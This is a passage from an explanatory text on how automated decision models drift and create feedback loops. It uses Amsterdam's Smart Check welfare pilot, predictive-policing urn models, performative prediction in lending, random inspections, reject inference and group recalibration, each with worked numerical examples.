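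Before the pilot, Amsterdam listed equal treatment as an advantage of the new approach in the Dutch government's algorithm register. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that internal tests had also found the model 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. When the model was used on nearly 1,600 live applications, it flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in late November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, so the comparison with caseworkers is less certain than the change in bias.

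Some of this failure came from the training data rather than from drift. More than half of the cases in that data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. If 7 per cent was the true rate and nothing else differed, then by the calculation used earlier for the lender, a score of 0.56 meant a probability of only about 9 per cent that a person deserved investigation, and the model would have flagged too many people from its first day.

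Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved that problem but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The applicants may have changed in the year or more between the test data and the pilot, which would be drift. The people who checked the applications may also have applied different standards, since the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. Chance could have contributed too. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the women and 16.4 per cent of the men. The difference would be 29 people, and chance would typically move it by about 15. Given these other explanations, Smart Check is only weak evidence of drift, though it is strong evidence that a model can pass a fairness test and fail in use.

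The project's manager wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Instead, the city went back to using its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found their selections biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### How decisions shape the next training set

Smart Check was trained on past investigations, so it could have learned caseworkers' mistakes. A model that keeps retraining on the results of its own decisions can also preserve an unintended imbalance.

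In the earlier example, two districts have equal rates of benefit fraud but get unequal numbers of visits. Suppose the office uses the results of 100 visits to plan the next 100.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 80 | 20 |
| Frauds found | 8 | 2 |
| Next visits, if the office follows the number of frauds | 80 | 20 |
| Frauds per visit | 10% | 10% |
| Next visits, if the office follows frauds per visit | 50 | 50 |

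If the office assigns staff in proportion to the number of frauds found in each district, the original split of staff will stay the same on average, however many months of data it collects. If it instead sends everyone to the district with the higher total, it will learn nothing more about the south.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this process for software that decides where to send police. They imagined an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in one area and a black ball for each in another. Every day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

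When the areas have equal crime rates, more data will not correct an uneven start, because the long-run split of visits is random, with odds that depend only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. With eight red balls for the first area and two black ones for the second, the first area receives 80 per cent of visits on average, and the second has only about a 2 per cent chance of ending up with more than half.

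Unequal crime rates cause the runaway loop of the title. If one area has a crime rate of 10 per cent and the other 11 per cent, the officer will eventually go only to the second, but this can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, an officer who started with 50 balls of each colour would make about 67,000 visits before she was going to the area with more crime even 60 per cent of the time. A system that discards old records moves faster, because each new record counts for more.

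Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data on recorded drug crime and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. In one simulation of two areas, the drug-use estimates implied that police should make 56.7 per cent of their visits to the first, but the simulated police ended up going only there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

Their correction discards records from an area in proportion to how often police go there. In the benefit example, the office would discard 80 per cent of the frauds it found in the north and 20 per cent in the south. On average this leaves 1.6 frauds from each district, so the records no longer favour the north. In the simulations, the corrected urns moved towards the right split. The same filter worked on the input to PredPol, a commercial policing program, although its predictions remained noisy.

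The model covers only two areas and assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. A benefit office that picks the most suspicious claimants in each district would break that assumption. Its 20 visits in the south would go to the 20 most suspicious people there, while its 80 in the north would include less suspicious people, so the south would appear to have more fraud per visit. The correction also can't help with an area nobody visits.

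### When the model changes the people it predicts

In the policing model, decisions affect the records but not the amount of crime. Decisions can also change the outcome itself, as when a lender charges borrowers who look risky more interest and the higher payments push them into default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts.

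They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the population that results when an organisation acts on that model. Each retraining finds the model that best fits the population produced by the previous one:

next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

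ε < γ / β

- ε, the sensitivity, is the furthest the population can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least that the loss curves upwards around the best model. If it is high, a slightly worse model has a clearly higher loss, so the data determine the model firmly.
- β, the smoothness, is the fastest that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. If it is high, a small change in the data can call for a large change in the model.

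In the simplest case, a model predicts one default rate for a whole group, and the loss is half the squared error. Both γ and β are then 1, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Suppose 6 per cent of the group would default at the lowest interest rate, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point by raising the interest they pay:

default rate = 6% + 0.5 × predicted rate

Here ε is 0.5. If the lender first predicts that 20 per cent of borrowers will default, 16 per cent do. It retrains and predicts 16 per cent, and 14 per cent default. After the next retraining 13 per cent default, and the rate approaches 12 per cent. If each point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points to the default rate, the predictions would rise from 20 to 30 to 42 per cent and so on until everyone defaulted.

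At 12 per cent the model is stable and its average prediction is exactly right, so it would pass a calibration check. But half of the defaults happen only because of the interest rates the lender sets using the model. If the model predicted zero and the lender charged everyone the lowest rate, 6 per cent would default. The average squared error would also fall from 0.106 to 0.06, because fewer borrowers would default. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the gap between the stable model and the best one is limited, and that the limit shrinks as ε falls. "Best" here means having the smallest prediction error, not producing the most profit for the lender or the most welfare for borrowers.

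A stable model can also be unfair. Suppose a second group has fewer savings, so each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.7 points to its default rate. At the lowest interest rate, 6 per cent of each group would default. Yet retraining settles on predicted default rates of 12 per cent for the first group and 20 per cent for the second, and the lender charges the second group more. Both predictions are accurate, and the theorem does not rule out this result.

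Retraining may also never settle if people's treatment changes sharply at a threshold. For example, a benefit office might inspect everyone when its model predicts a fraud rate of 50 per cent or more, and nobody otherwise. If inspections deter all fraud and everyone cheats without them, each new model will predict the opposite of the last. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same pattern. Since many automated decisions depend on thresholds, an organisation can't assume that its system meets their condition for retraining to settle.

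Later work relaxes the condition in particular cases. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining can converge with a more sensitive population if only part of the data responds to the model. If at least 40 per cent of the data never responded, the limit in the lending example would rise from 1 to 1.67, and a sensitivity of 1.2 would no longer prevent convergence. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without strong convexity by making a different assumption about how the population responds. Without such changes, convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three original conditions fails, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026).

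Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, but had to assume how borrowers would respond to the model. They also assumed that the same model always produces the same population. A recession or a change in the law breaks that assumption, so their theorem covers only drift that the model causes.

### Lending to some of the people the model would refuse

The most direct way to recover missing outcomes is to approve a few refused applicants at random. The lender in the earlier example refuses 2,000 people, and the share of them who would default falls from 30 to 12 per cent without its knowledge. By the formula used earlier for reviewers, it would need about 76 random loans before the change and as many after it to detect the fall. If it makes 80, or 4 per cent of its refusals, the results would be:

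| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected defaults among 80 random loans | 24 | About 10 |
| Lender's result on those loans | −40 | +32 |
| Result if it lent to all 2,000 | −1,000 | +800 |

Losing 40 is a small price for discovering that the whole group has become profitable. Smaller changes are much harder to detect, and detecting a fall from 30 to 25 per cent would take about 1,250 loans in each period. When the lender retrains the model, it should count each of the 80 borrowers 25 times, so that they represent all 2,000 refused applicants.

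The ethical objection is that the lender approves these 80 people for the sake of its data, though before the change it expects 24 of them to default. It could offer smaller loans or write off the debts, but borrowers would then behave differently, and the lender would learn less about ordinary loans. Approval by lottery also leaves 1,920 similar people without a loan, although all 2,000 had the same chance. The objection is stronger in a criminal court, because high-risk defendants whom judges released at random could commit crimes against other people.

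### Random inspections

To learn about people its model ignores, a benefit office could set aside 20 of its 100 monthly visits for claimants chosen at random from both districts. If 10 per cent of claimants commit fraud, those visits would uncover two frauds on average. If visits chosen by the model usually uncover fraud 30 per cent of the time, the office would find about four fewer frauds a month in exchange for a fair sample.

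Random visits are a good way to break the feedback loop, but they detect drift slowly. To detect a rise in the fraud rate from 10 to 15 per cent, the office would need about 680 visits in each period, which would take almost three years at 20 a month.

On average, 18 of the 20 people the office visits at random each month have done nothing wrong, and the office has no reason to suspect any of the 20. Lighthouse Reports notes that Amsterdam's investigators can request bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and that such investigations can be traumatic. Random selection at least spreads this burden evenly. The office could reduce it by checking documents first, but it would then miss fraud that only a visit reveals.

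### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders also try to infer the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as the model predicted. In the lending example, it assumes that 600 of the 2,000 would have defaulted both before and after the change, although the true number has fallen to 240. A model trained on those guesses will repeat the old model's error, even though it appears to have more data behind it.

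Credit bureau records of refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere provide better evidence, though these applicants are unlikely to be typical of those refused, since another lender accepted them. A lender could also compare lenient loan officers with strict ones, as the New York bail study did with judges, but only if its officers apply different standards to similar applicants.

Inferring whether rejected applicants would have defaulted costs a lender little and puts nobody in debt. But the lender may then refuse people because of defaults that it only inferred. If it uses credit bureau records, it also has to track the finances of people who never became its customers.

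### Recalibrating each group

If the scores are wrong for only one group, the lender can correct that group's scores once it has enough repayment data to measure the error. This is cheaper than building a new model, and it can avoid the harm that full retraining did to one subgroup in Singh and colleagues' insurance example. But in the study of US veterans' surgery, corrections applied to all patients at once sometimes reduced a gap between groups and sometimes widened it, so the lender would have to recheck each group after a correction.

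More encouragingly, John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, reports that recalibration by group cut the demographic parity gap (the difference in flagging rates) by 0.026 without changing the model's AUROC. John describes the data as covering loans from 2015 to 2024, but also refers to a "multi-year simulation" with "simulated recessionary conditions" and leaves tests on real bank data to future work. The result therefore demonstrates the method but isn't evidence from a working lender. The stable AUROC is also less reassuring than it seems, because moving the thresholds for different groups can't change it. A smaller parity gap doesn't mean the scores are more accurate either, since the groups may default at different rates.

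One objection to correcting scores by group is that it treats applicants with the same old score differently. If defaults have halved only in the south, the lender should approve a southern applicant with an old score of 25 per cent but refuse a northern one with the same score. Many people would accept this difference between regions because it corrects an error. But correcting by ethnicity would require the lender to collect sensitive data and treat applicants differently because of it, which discrimination law may forbid even if the correction makes the scores more accurate.

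Amsterdam avoided that problem by using nationality to reweight its training data but not to score applicants. However, the correction did not hold up in live use.
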